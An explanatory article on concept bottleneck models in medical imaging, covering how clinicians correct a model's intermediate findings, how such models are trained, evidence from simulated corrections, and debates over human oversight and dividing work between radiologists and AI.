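# Clinicians correcting a model's intermediate findings before it reaches a diagnosis

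## How a diagnostic model with editable findings works

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts a short list of features a person can check, then computes an answer from that list. Suppose a radiologist uses one to read a breast ultrasound. The model lists a lesion's margin as smooth and estimates the chance of cancer at about 40%, but she sees a jagged margin. She can change that entry, and the model recomputes the chance of cancer from the corrected list. An ordinary image classifier goes straight from pixels to a probability, so she could only accept or reject its output. Clinicians call these features findings, and machine-learning researchers call them concepts. Correcting one is called an intervention in the technical literature.

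The margin is a likely and important place for such a disagreement. Radiologists describe a breast lesion's shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and the look of the tissue behind it in a standard vocabulary, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Marini, Castaneda and colleagues (2022), in *No sonographer, no radiologist*, compared S-Detect, a commercial Samsung tool that lists these features, with an expert's reading of the same scans. The two disagreed on whether the margin was sharply defined in 11 of 73 masses. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, retrained their system, IBUS, with one type of BI-RADS descriptor left out at a time. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one.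 Leaving out the margin lowered the AUC the most, from 0.824 to 0.781.

### The two parts and the correction

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and wrote it as f(g(x)). The encoder g takes the image x and returns a list of numbers, one for each finding. The diagnosis step f takes that list, and nothing else, and returns the diagnosis. A correction leaves both functions as they are. It replaces one or more entries in the list g(x) with the clinician's own values, which gives an edited list c̃, and then f runs again:

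corrected diagnosis = f(c̃), where c̃ holds the clinician's value for each finding she changed and the model's value for every other finding.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition. In a partial correction, a clinician changes some wrong findings and leaves others as predicted. Researchers often test models this way, with a limit on how many findings are corrected. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, reports accuracy after correcting up to one, up to three, and all of the uncertain findings.

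It matters that f takes only the findings as input. Many models show findings next to a diagnosis without deriving the diagnosis from them. Koh and colleagues describe a network that computes both from the image in parallel, so editing the findings has no effect on the diagnosis. Other designs feed the diagnosis step both the image and the findings. The direct path from the image, called a side channel, can weaken the effect of a correction. IBUS is closer to this second kind because its classifier uses a blend of image features and descriptor features.

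A clinician can correct a finding without claiming that it causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which swelling is correlated with severe arthritis but doesn't cause it. Entering the right value for swelling could still improve the predicted grade, because the edit changes the model's record of the patient and the predictor f has learned how that record correlates with the grade.

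### A worked example

The following model is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. It has three findings, each with a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (present): an irregular margin, a non-parallel orientation (the lesion is at least as deep as it is wide) and shadowing (a dark band in the tissue behind it). The diagnosis step is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted findings to get the log-odds of malignancy:

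log-odds = −2 + 2.5 × irregular margin + 1.2 × non-parallel orientation + 0.8 × shadowing

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of malignancy, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The encoder predicts 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The radiologist sees that the margin is irregular and sets its value to 1.

| | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Value after correction | Contribution |
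|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.00 | | −2.00 |
| Irregular margin | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Non-parallel orientation | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Shadowing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Log-odds | | | −0.51 | | 1.74 |
| Probability of malignancy | | | 0.38 | | 0.85 |

The whole change comes from the margin, which moved by 0.9. Its weight is 2.5, so the log-odds rise by 2.25, which multiplies the odds of cancer by about 9.5. If she had instead corrected the shadowing to 1, the probability would have risen only to 0.53. The effect of a correction depends on how wrong the value was and on its weight in f.

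Swings this large occur in real systems. When Zhong and colleagues removed the descriptor "indistinct" from one malignant case, the predicted probability of malignancy dropped by 0.744. In a benign case, removing "hypoechoic" (darker than fat) raised the probability by 0.333 and made the model's answer wrong.

The term "irregular margin" is loose usage. In the American College of Radiology's official list of BI-RADS terms, the *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), "irregular" describes shape. A margin is either circumscribed, meaning sharp all the way round, or non-circumscribed, which includes indistinct, angular, microlobulated and spiculated edges.

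### Training the two parts

*Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) describes a real model, developed on 8,854 images from 994 women, that closely resembles the invented one. It detects a lesion, classifies each of five BI-RADS findings as "suggests cancer" or "suggests benign", and derives the probability of cancer from them. To build such a model, developers need images with both the diagnosis and an expert's annotation of every finding. They can then train the part that predicts findings and the part that derives the diagnosis in any of three ways, which Koh and colleagues compared.

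In independent training, developers fit g to predict the annotated findings from the image, and separately fit f to predict the diagnosis from the annotated findings. They combine the two only when the model goes into use, so f then receives g's predictions, including any errors, even though it was trained on clean annotations.

Sequential training removes that mismatch. Developers fit g first and then fit f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's typical errors, for example by giving less weight to a finding that g often gets wrong. Bunnell and colleagues trained the lesion detector first, then the part that predicts findings, then the cancer classifier, and froze the earlier parts at each stage.

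Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single sum:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings

In joint training, λ sets how much the findings count. When λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary classifier whose intermediate values may not match their names. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice of training method affects how well the model uses corrections. A corrected value is a clean annotation, or close to one, and only an independently trained f has learned from clean annotations. Without corrections, however, the independent model can be less accurate. When Koh and colleagues graded arthritis from 0 to 3 on knee x-rays, the typical error was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the other two. Once they replaced all ten findings with the annotated values, the independent model had the lower error. *Uncertainty-Aware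 Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the same trade-off in general terms: independent training keeps the findings closest to their human meaning but tends to predict worse. A hospital that expects its radiologists to correct findings often might reasonably want a different model from one that expects few corrections.

### Yes/no values and probabilities

Developers also choose how to store a finding. A soft finding is a probability, like the 0.1 for the margin above, or the raw score (logit) used to compute it. A hard finding is either 0 or 1. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) rounds the probability to get a hard finding, while *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that randomly draws a 0 or 1, using the probability as the chance of drawing a 1.

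With rounding, the invented model would pass on 0, 1 and 0, and the first probability would be 0.31 instead of 0.38. The probability after correction would stay at 0.85. Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty, so a margin value of 0.45 counts the same as 0.01. But it makes correction simple, because the clinician only changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and f still receives the kind of value it always has. Soft findings keep the uncertainty, but their exact decimals can also carry information about the diagnosis that is unrelated to the margin, a problem known as leakage.

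The software also has to convert the clinician's correction into a number. If the model outputs 0.1 for "irregular" and the clinician says the finding is present, the software needs a value to replace 0.1. Bunnell and colleagues tried two options, a minimal correction that moves the value just past halfway, to 0.51, and a maximal one that moves it to 0.99. In the invented model, the same judgement by the radiologist then gives a probability of malignancy of 0.63 with the minimal correction and 0.85 with the maximal one. Choosing a value is harder with logits, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training logits for "absent" and the 95th for "present", a choice they call ad hoc.

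### What counts as a finding

Descriptors such as margin and orientation are the most common kind of finding, and they have reached the market. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared version 3.6 of Koios DS, an ultrasound product, in November 2024. According to the summary that the manufacturer, Koios Medical, submitted to the agency, reproduced in Innolitics' *Koios DS*, the software proposes five descriptors of a thyroid nodule, and the physician can edit each of them. A published clinical scoring system then turns the descriptors into a risk level. The software does not predict one margin descriptor, growth of the nodule beyond the thyroid, so only the physician can enter it. An optional "AI Adapter" also raises or lowers the risk level based on the image alone. The physician can see this side channel and switch it off.

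An editable finding can also be an outline. Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, built a three-stage model that assesses whether a fetal ultrasound scan meets the standard for taking measurements. The first stage outlines the anatomy, the second derives properties such as the angle and symmetry of the view, and the third classifies the scan. An expert can redraw an outline, which reruns both later stages, or correct a property directly. S-Detect, as described in *Evaluation of the Quadri-Planes Method in Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Breast Lesions*, lets the operator adjust only the traced border of the lesion, after which the software lists the BI-RADS features and returns "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant".

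Measurements can be linked more strictly than other findings, because some follow from others by arithmetic. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a brain tumour has responded to treatment. Its encoder estimates the tumour's size on an earlier and a later scan. Fixed formulas then calculate the percentage change and check it against clinical thresholds, one of which marks growth of 40% or more in volume as progression. As an invented example, suppose the model estimates the volumes at 10 and 13 cubic centimetres. That is growth of 30%, below the threshold. If a radiologist corrects the second volume to 15, the formulas update the findings that depend on it, so they cannot contradict the correction. The growth becomes 50%, the progression flag switches on, and the final classifier runs on the new values.

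Finally, a finding may be a sentence in the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, such as one placing a mass in the right lung. No formula guarantees that the answer will change to match an edit to that sentence. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edit single details of this sort and check whether it does.

### Three different outcomes

Claims that corrections "improve diagnosis" can refer to any of three outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

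The model's accuracy after correction is the easiest result to measure because it doesn't require a clinician. Researchers replace the predicted findings in a test set with the reference labels and score the new diagnoses. This method, called oracle correction, assumes that someone noticed the error and knew the right value. The reference labels may also be one person's reading, as in the breast-ultrasound data of Bunnell and colleagues, where a single radiologist supplied them. When a second radiologist read a sample, the two radiologists' agreement was 0.73 for the lesion's margin but only 0.31 for the features behind the lesion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

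The combined accuracy of clinician and model depends on the clinician's final decision. She may miss an error in the model's margin finding, change a margin that was right, or fix the margin and then disregard the new probability. Koh and colleagues thought their results hinted that a radiologist working with such a model could beat either alone, but said that showing this "would require more careful human studies". Bogani and colleagues separated the model's accuracy from that of the people using it. Each participant who had the model's help saw ten cases, of which the model got eight right, so its starting accuracy was 80% for everyone, and the study measured how often the participants were right. Zhong and colleagues tested IBUS alone and also had eight radiologists read with its assistance, which helped them detect more of the cancers. That result covers assistance as a whole, and editing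 findings is only one way a reader might use it.

A better probability helps a patient only if it leads to better care. In the worked example, the correction raised the probability of cancer from 0.38 to 0.85. Both figures fall in the ACR's "suspicious" category, which covers any lesion with a likelihood of malignancy above 2% and below 95%. The recommended step for these lesions is a tissue diagnosis, usually a biopsy, so if the radiologist takes the model's figures at face value, the patient has a biopsy either way. A correction would spare her the biopsy only if it lowered the probability to 2% or less, where follow-up imaging replaces biopsy. The invented model cannot go that low, because it gives 0.12 even when all three findings are absent.

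## The case for correcting findings

Supporters of editable findings see diagnosis as two tasks, one suited to clinicians and the other to computers. The first is to judge each feature of an image or a patient, such as whether a margin is sharp or a knee has a bone spur. The second is to combine those judgements into a probability. Clinicians spend years learning to judge features, but few could work out in their heads how much a jagged margin should count against a reassuring shape and orientation. A computer can learn such weights from thousands of past cases. Supporters therefore argue that when a model misjudges a margin, the clinician should correct that finding and leave the weighing to the model.

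### Doctors observe and computers combine

This division of labour is much older than concept bottleneck models. By 1972 doctors in Leeds were testing a program that the surgeon F. T. de Dombal had helped develop to diagnose patients with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor examined the patient and recorded the symptoms and signs on a form. The program used Bayes's theorem to compare them with the records of earlier patients and gave a probability for each of several diseases. Its only input was the doctor's observations, just as the findings are the only input to the diagnosis step of a concept bottleneck model. Even so, in its first trial it picked the right disease more often than the senior doctors.

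A much larger study followed, with 16,737 patients at eight centres. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had the program. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases at baseline and 65.3% in the later period. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The second result concerns patients' care, which none of the modern experiments described below measured.

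The study had no randomised control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues gave some doctors the form for recording findings but not the computer. Those doctors' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%, while doctors with both reached 64.8%, so more than half of the gain came from recording the findings systematically. The program's own leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors entered. The figures cover different sets of cases, but they are no evidence that doctor and program together did better than the program alone.

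Radiologists tried the same idea on mammograms, where the findings are visual. *Reading and decision aids for improved accuracy and standardization of mammographic diagnosis* (D'Orsi, Getty and Swets, 1992) describes how the researchers asked five expert readers which features they used. After perceptual tests and a consensus meeting, the experts rated each feature in 150 mammograms, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate a weight for each feature. Six other radiologists then read a different set of mammograms, first in their usual way and later with a checklist for rating the features. A computer program turned their ratings into an advisory probability of cancer.

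With the two aids, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) rose by about 0.05 when their specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they cleared) stayed at 0.85. On the more difficult cases the gain was about 0.15, or 15 more cancers caught in every 100. *Enhancing and evaluating diagnostic accuracy* (Swets, Getty and Pickett, 1991), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the benefit grew steadily as the researchers narrowed the set to harder cases. This fits the supporters' argument, because a reader most needs help weighing the features when they conflict. But the aided reading always came second, so practice may have contributed to the gain, and the checklist and the computer were again tested together.

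Some recent evidence, though weak, also suggests that clinicians struggle with long lists of findings. In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts with dermatology training to diagnose skin lesions from written findings alone, without the image. Answers scored from −2 (confidently wrong) to +2 (confidently right). The average was 0.67 when the text listed every annotated finding and 1.17 when it listed a short selection. However, the selection method used rules tied to each case's true diagnosis, so the short lists probably favoured the right answer.

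In the abdominal pain and mammography studies, the doctor supplied every finding. A concept bottleneck model fills in the findings first, and the clinician changes only those she thinks are wrong. This saves her work, but the older studies do not show whether she will examine a case as closely when the findings are already filled in.

### Fixing an error where it starts

Supporters also argue that a clinician who disagrees with an ordinary classifier can only overrule it, and so loses whatever the model got right. If she can correct a single finding instead, she keeps the model's other findings and the way it weighs them. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who realises that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur. She can remove the spur from the model's findings and see how much of the predicted severity depended on it. A colleague who later disagrees with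 the new grade can check that one edit against the x-ray.

Koh and colleagues expect the design to work best where people can identify the findings more easily than the answer. Their example is a bird's wing colour, which most people can name even if they can't name the species. They also think medicine is a promising setting because doctors define many diseases by standard findings. Bunnell and colleagues add that their breast ultrasound model's findings come from the vocabulary radiologists already use, so a radiologist can check them without first translating them into her own terms.

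### Experiments with simulated corrections

Most of the recent evidence comes from oracle correction. Later studies followed the approach of Koh and colleagues, who used 36,369 observations of knees, each covering one knee at one visit. The ten findings described bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. The researchers used a separate set of patients to rank the findings by how much correcting each one alone improved the predicted grade, then corrected them in that order for every knee in the test set. Correcting the top two lowered the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

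Bunnell and colleagues corrected every finding that their breast ultrasound model had misclassified. In the version with the simplest diagnosis step, the minimal correction, which set each of these findings to 0.51, raised the AUC from 0.863 to 0.885. This gain of 0.022 is modest, but it is more than twice the gain reported in their abstract, where they give the starting AUC as 0.876. In their results, 0.876 is the AUC of a separate model that doesn't use findings. The gain depended on the design, since a version with a side channel stayed at 0.875 after the same corrections. The maximal correction lowered the AUC in every version.

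The largest gains come from a system for telling melanoma from harmless moles. The system, described in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust in Skin Lesion* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2024), joins two existing models without training either. A vision-language model scores how well the image matches descriptions such as "irregular border", and the system writes the best matches into a prompt. A language model then uses the prompt to choose a diagnosis. In the journal version (2025), Patrício and colleagues argue that clinicians can correct plain text more easily than the numbers inside an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

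To simulate a clinician's corrections, the researchers replaced all the findings from MONET, a vision-language model, with the dataset's own annotations. They tested this with two language models, the medically trained MMed and the general-purpose Mistral. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on three sets of images. Guessing would score 50%. The last row shows MMed's score with uncorrected findings from ExpLICD, another vision-language model for skin images.

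| Source of findings | Language model | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | MMed | 64.3% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| Reference labels | MMed | 75.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| MONET | Mistral | 67.2% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Reference labels | Mistral | 73.4% | 72.6% | 58.0% |
| ExpLICD | MMed | 78.1% | 78.6% | 76.0% |

These corrections may have changed which features the language model received, as well as fixing wrong values. MONET used its own list of descriptions, while the reference labels apparently came from each dataset's list. If so, part of the gain may come from the change of list.

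Yang and colleagues also tested corrections on Derm7pt. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to write a short rationale with about six findings and then a diagnosis. When the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong, they replaced the wrong findings with the reference labels and had the model generate the diagnosis again. Of the 395 test cases, 73 met this condition and needed 2.26 corrections each on average. Accuracy over the whole test set rose from 80.76% to 85.82%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model needed an average of 6.56 corrections in each of 82 cases, and its accuracy rose from 78.99% to 83.04%.

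The rise for Yang and colleagues' model amounts to 20 more correct diagnoses, so corrections fixed the diagnosis in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. For the ordinary concept bottleneck model, they fixed it in 16 of 82, or 20%. In most of the cases, the model was still wrong after the researchers had corrected every wrong finding it used.

The gain from correcting findings varies even within a single study. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) built models for three cancer-imaging tasks using annotated findings from 10% of the training patients. They made up for the missing annotations with statistics on how often each finding occurs in benign and malignant cases. They then corrected every finding that fell on the wrong side of the model's threshold. The AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses on mammograms, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications, and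 from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules on CT scans.

### Why the gains differ so much

The gain from oracle correction is how much better the diagnosis step performs with the reference findings than with the predicted ones. A small gain can mean that the predicted findings were already good, that even perfect findings are not enough to determine the diagnosis, or that the diagnosis step uses the findings poorly.

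The quality of the predicted findings partly explains why corrections help more in some tasks than in others. In Ma and Gilhuijs's study, the model predicted findings worst for lung nodules, with an average AUC of 0.642, where 0.5 is chance. That left the most to correct, and corrections helped most with nodules. But quality doesn't explain the difference between the other two tasks, because corrections helped more with calcifications than with masses even though the model predicted the findings for calcifications better (0.787 versus 0.741).

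A large gain from correction can also reflect poor initial findings. In the table above, MMed with MONET's findings did little better than guessing on Derm7pt, and correcting every finding added about 20 percentage points. Switching to ExpLICD's uncorrected findings instead added 18 points. On PH2, ExpLICD's findings gave a better result than the reference labels did. Anyone deciding whether to build a correction tool should therefore compare it with the best available predictor of findings, which may provide much of the same benefit.

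How closely the diagnosis is tied to the findings also matters. Radiologists use the knee findings directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so the right findings give a model most of the information it needs to predict that grade. The construction of the dataset strengthens the link. Readers assessed most of the findings only in people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers set those findings to zero for everyone else. A reference value above zero for one of these findings therefore also shows that a reader judged the person to have arthritis at some point. Some of the improvement in the knee experiment may come from this extra information.

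The lung nodule result has a similar problem. The "malignancy" the model predicts is the median of radiologists' ratings of how malignant the nodule looks, and Ma and Gilhuijs left out nodules with the middle score. Most of the reference findings, such as lobulation and spiculation, are also median ratings by radiologists, so correcting them gives the model more of the opinion it has to predict. This probably helps explain why the gain was so much larger for nodules than for the two breast tasks. In the breast-ultrasound study, where the diagnosis came from a cancer registry instead of a reader's impression, the gain was 0.022. Gains tend to be smaller when the diagnosis doesn't come from readers' impressions, but MMed still gained 19 points on the HAM10000 images that Patrício and colleagues used, which had biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

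In the same experiment, results depended heavily on which model made the diagnosis. MMed reached 80% on HAM10000 and Mistral only 58%, although both received the same reference findings for each lesion. Even if a clinician corrected every finding, the tool would still perform poorly with Mistral making the diagnosis.

Developers have no simple rule for choosing a diagnosis step that responds well to corrections. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped less when a linear formula replaced a small neural network, although the two had been about equally accurate before correction. They could not explain why. Bunnell and colleagues found the opposite, with minimal corrections producing a gain of 0.022 in their linear version and 0.010 in their non-linear version. Developers probably have to test each model with corrections, because its accuracy without them is a poor guide to how it will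 respond.

Finally, some findings matter more than others, so the average gain depends on which ones the model tends to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that their breast-ultrasound system missed more cancers whichever type of descriptor they left out, but only leaving out the margin also changed its specificity significantly. Correcting margin errors is therefore likely to help most. However, Bunnell and colleagues' model already predicted the margin well, with an AUC of 0.916, and was weakest on the features behind the lesion, at 0.616. If other models resemble these two, clinicians will find fewer errors in the margin, where a correction would help most.

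### What the simulations assume

In all of these experiments, the simulated clinician already knows which findings are wrong, which Ma and Gilhuijs list as a limitation of their study. A real clinician has to find the errors herself, and she will miss some and may change findings that were correct. The reported gains therefore look more like an upper limit than a forecast, although a clinician could in principle do better than a reference label that is itself wrong.

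The assumption that the clinician knows a finding's correct value is less extreme than it sounds, because many reference labels are one person's opinion. In the knee dataset, two readers assessed the overall grade and joint space narrowing, but only one assessed everything else, so Koh and colleagues hoped that a single radiologist's corrections might be enough in practice.

However, the radiologist using the model would usually not be the one who labelled its training data. In the breast-ultrasound study, the same radiologist labelled the training and test images, so the simulated corrections always matched the way the model had learned to use each term. The second radiologist often read the same lesions differently, especially the features behind the lesion, which the model also predicted worst. Many of the simulated corrections were therefore probably to a finding on which the two radiologists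 often disagreed. If the second radiologist had made the corrections, the model would have received different values, and the study doesn't show whether it would still have improved.

Yang and colleagues corrected only cases that the model had diagnosed wrongly, so the corrections could not lower its accuracy. They compare this to a hospital where clinicians review only flagged, high-risk cases. But a hospital doesn't yet know which diagnoses are wrong, so it would have to flag cases using something like the model's uncertainty. Some correctly diagnosed cases would be flagged too, and correcting findings in those could make the diagnosis wrong.

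In the published figures, the model's findings were 76.76% accurate and it used about six per case, so the average rationale contained about 1.4 wrong findings. That makes roughly 550 wrong findings in the test set, of which only about 165 were in the 73 cases that the researchers corrected. Most of the others must have been in cases where the diagnosis was right. Fixing those findings could have turned some of the diagnoses wrong, because even a correct edit can do that. The model started with 319 correct diagnoses and the corrections added 20, so losing 20 of the 319, about 6%, would have cancelled the gain.

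The simulations also leave out the clinician's own diagnosis. Someone who can correctly judge every feature of a lesion may already know what it is, in which case a better answer from the model adds little. The mammography researchers could measure the benefit to the reader because they had the same six radiologists read with and without the aids, a comparison the oracle experiments lack.

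## The case against, and the alternatives

Sceptics can accept the gains seen in simulations and still doubt that editable findings help in a clinic, where someone has to spot the errors first. A clinician could also use her judgement in simpler ways, by overruling the diagnosis, reading the image before seeing the model's output, or taking some cases and leaving the rest to the model.

### What has to go right

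When a radiologist sees a jagged margin where the model has listed a smooth one, her correction improves the final decision only if all six conditions in this table hold.

| Condition | How it can fail | In oracle correction |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is wrong | The findings are right, but the diagnosis step weighs them badly | Checked against reference labels |
| The clinician looks at it | She goes straight to the diagnosis | Assumed |
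| She notices the error | She accepts the value the model has filled in | Assumed |
| She enters the right value | She picks the wrong descriptor | Assumed |
| The diagnosis step uses it | A side channel or a low weight leaves the answer almost unchanged | Tested |
| She acts on the new diagnosis | She has already made up her mind | Left out |

Modest failure rates at each step of a correction can greatly reduce the number of diagnoses fixed. In the skin-lesion experiment by Yang and colleagues, simulated corrections fixed 20 of 73 wrong diagnoses. Suppose a real clinician looked at the wrong finding in 80% of those 20 cases, noticed the error in 70% of the cases where she looked, then entered the right value 90% of the time, and acted on the new diagnosis 90% of the time. She would complete all four steps in about 45% of the cases, fixing roughly 9 of the 73 diagnoses instead of 20. These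 rates are invented, and the calculation assumes each case has a single error.

That estimate counts only lost benefits and leaves out any harm she does by changing findings that were right.

### Oversight that only reassures

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made the best-known argument that human checks on algorithms can reassure people without protecting them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Green concludes that people cannot provide the required oversight, and that they often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm.

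Green thinks such policies also do harm. Officials feel safe adopting a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and when it fails, that person gets the blame instead of the vendor or the agency. In an op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he warned against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms". He has since said that oversight fails partly because the overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

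Green writes about government, but his argument also applies to hospitals. A hospital might choose a less accurate model because radiologists can correct its findings. If they seldom do, patients would have been better off with the more accurate model, even if its findings couldn't be corrected. Checks have also failed in medicine. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation.

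Blame is disputed in medicine too. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that, in October 2026, provider groups were lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. The groups argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools. Editable findings could weaken their case, because a developer could point out that the radiologist was shown the wrong margin and didn't correct it.

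Supporters can reasonably reply that a radiologist checking a margin has the image in front of her and years of practice at reading margins, while an official reviewing a risk score may have no independent way to tell whether it is right. A list of findings also gives her something specific to check. A record of the edits would help assign blame by showing whether the model or the radiologist got the finding wrong, although it could count against her as easily as for her.

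Green's own remedy is compatible with this reply. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Editable findings could pass that test if trials showed that clinicians catch and fix errors. Such trials are scarce in radiology, where most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

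### Overriding the diagnosis

The simplest alternative is to let the clinician reject the model's diagnosis and record her own. Editing the findings may then add little. Once she has seen the jagged margin, she has reason to suspect cancer and can order a biopsy without waiting for a new probability. In the invented breast-ultrasound example, the probabilities before and after the correction were both high enough to warrant a biopsy.

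Overriding the diagnosis can also fix errors that correcting the findings cannot. In 53 of Yang and colleagues' 73 skin-lesion cases, the model's diagnosis was still wrong after the corrections. A clinician who recognised the disease could have overruled it.

A clinician who overrides the model's diagnosis has to know the right one, and she gets no help with weighing the findings. Correcting a finding and overriding a diagnosis both require her to notice an error, so the choice between them depends partly on whether she is better at spotting wrong findings or wrong diagnoses.

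Chen and colleagues found some evidence that a specific correction helps an AI system more than a plain rejection. They replayed hospital admissions and written cases in stages to language models and agents built on them, and stopped each run at the system's first error that someone could act on. The same system then continued from that point with either an instruction to reject its decision and reconsider, or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason for it. Across 150 errors rated by physicians, the specific correction resolved 73.6% and the plain rejection 24.8%.

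New and potentially unsafe decisions followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections within the next two stages, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. A bare rejection also differs from an override, because the system had to try again without being told the answer, whereas a clinician who overrides a diagnosis supplies it. The results therefore suggest that telling a system exactly what it got wrong works better than telling it to think again, but they don't show whether editing works better than overriding.

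A tool that lets clinicians edit its findings can also let them override its diagnosis. Sceptics argue that editing has to improve on overriding by enough to justify the extra time it takes.

### When the model is the better judge

Clinicians' corrections can also make a good model less accurate. Suppose that a model is correct on a yes-or-no finding in 900 of 1,000 cases, a radiologist is correct in 850, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 220 cases, with the model right in 135 and the radiologist right in 85. If she changes the finding whenever she disagrees, the final findings will all match her own, and the number of correct ones will fall from 900 to 850.

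Supporters can answer that the radiologist doesn't have to act on every disagreement. Suppose she changes only the 60 findings she feels surest about and is right in 45 of them. The number of correct findings then rises to 930, more than she or the model would get alone. For yes-or-no findings, editing improves the list as long as more than half of the changes are right. A radiologist who is less accurate than the model overall can still meet that standard if she can tell which of her disagreements are likely to be right.

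"Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, said in an interview for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He had earlier told Radiology Today that AI assistance often underperforms because radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes dismiss valid AI findings, which he calls automation neglect. Either mistake could undermine the correction of a model's findings, since radiologists could leave its errors in place or introduce new ones by rejecting findings that were right.

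### Dividing the work

Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research, proposed in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should mostly do separate jobs. RSNA describes three ways to arrange this:

- **AI first.** The AI does the opening part of the work, such as assembling the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
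- **Doctor first.** The radiologist starts the diagnostic work, and the AI handles complementary tasks such as writing the report and recommending follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI manages some cases alone, radiologists manage others, and the two share the rest. In screening, for example, the AI could clear normal results and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

A hospital could switch between these arrangements. The editorial describes a hypothetical trauma centre that uses the AI-first arrangement for chest x-rays overnight and the doctor-first one when it teaches residents.

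Supporters of editable findings also describe their design as a division of labour. In a concept bottleneck model, however, the clinician and the computer both judge the margin, and the clinician has to decide whose judgement to keep. Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid this kind of overlap. The old abdominal pain program in Leeds had no overlap in judging the findings, because the doctor supplied them all.

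Supporters of correcting intermediate findings can point to weaknesses in the proposal to divide cases between the AI and radiologists. The editorial presents an argument, and its authors call for pilot programmes to test it. They also believe that current evidence favours neither complete automation nor fully integrated assistance. Dividing cases creates a risk, since nobody will catch a wrong finding in a scan that the AI has cleared alone. When the AI and the radiologist share a case, they still need a way to combine their judgements, which could be an editable list of findings.

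Allocation also requires a rule for deciding who gets which case. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, write the loss on each case as follows:

loss = (1 − r) × error of the AI + r × (error of the final answer with human input + cost of asking)

Here r is 0 if the AI decides alone and 1 if the system asks a person. Suppose the AI's expected error is 0.10 and the penalty for using a radiologist's time, on the same scale, is 0.02. If her input would reduce the expected error to 0.06, the total for asking her is 0.08, so the system should ask. If it would reduce the error only to 0.09, the total is 0.11 and the AI should decide alone. Even with the same AI and radiologist, the better choice can differ between a busy day and a quiet one because the penalty for using her time changes.

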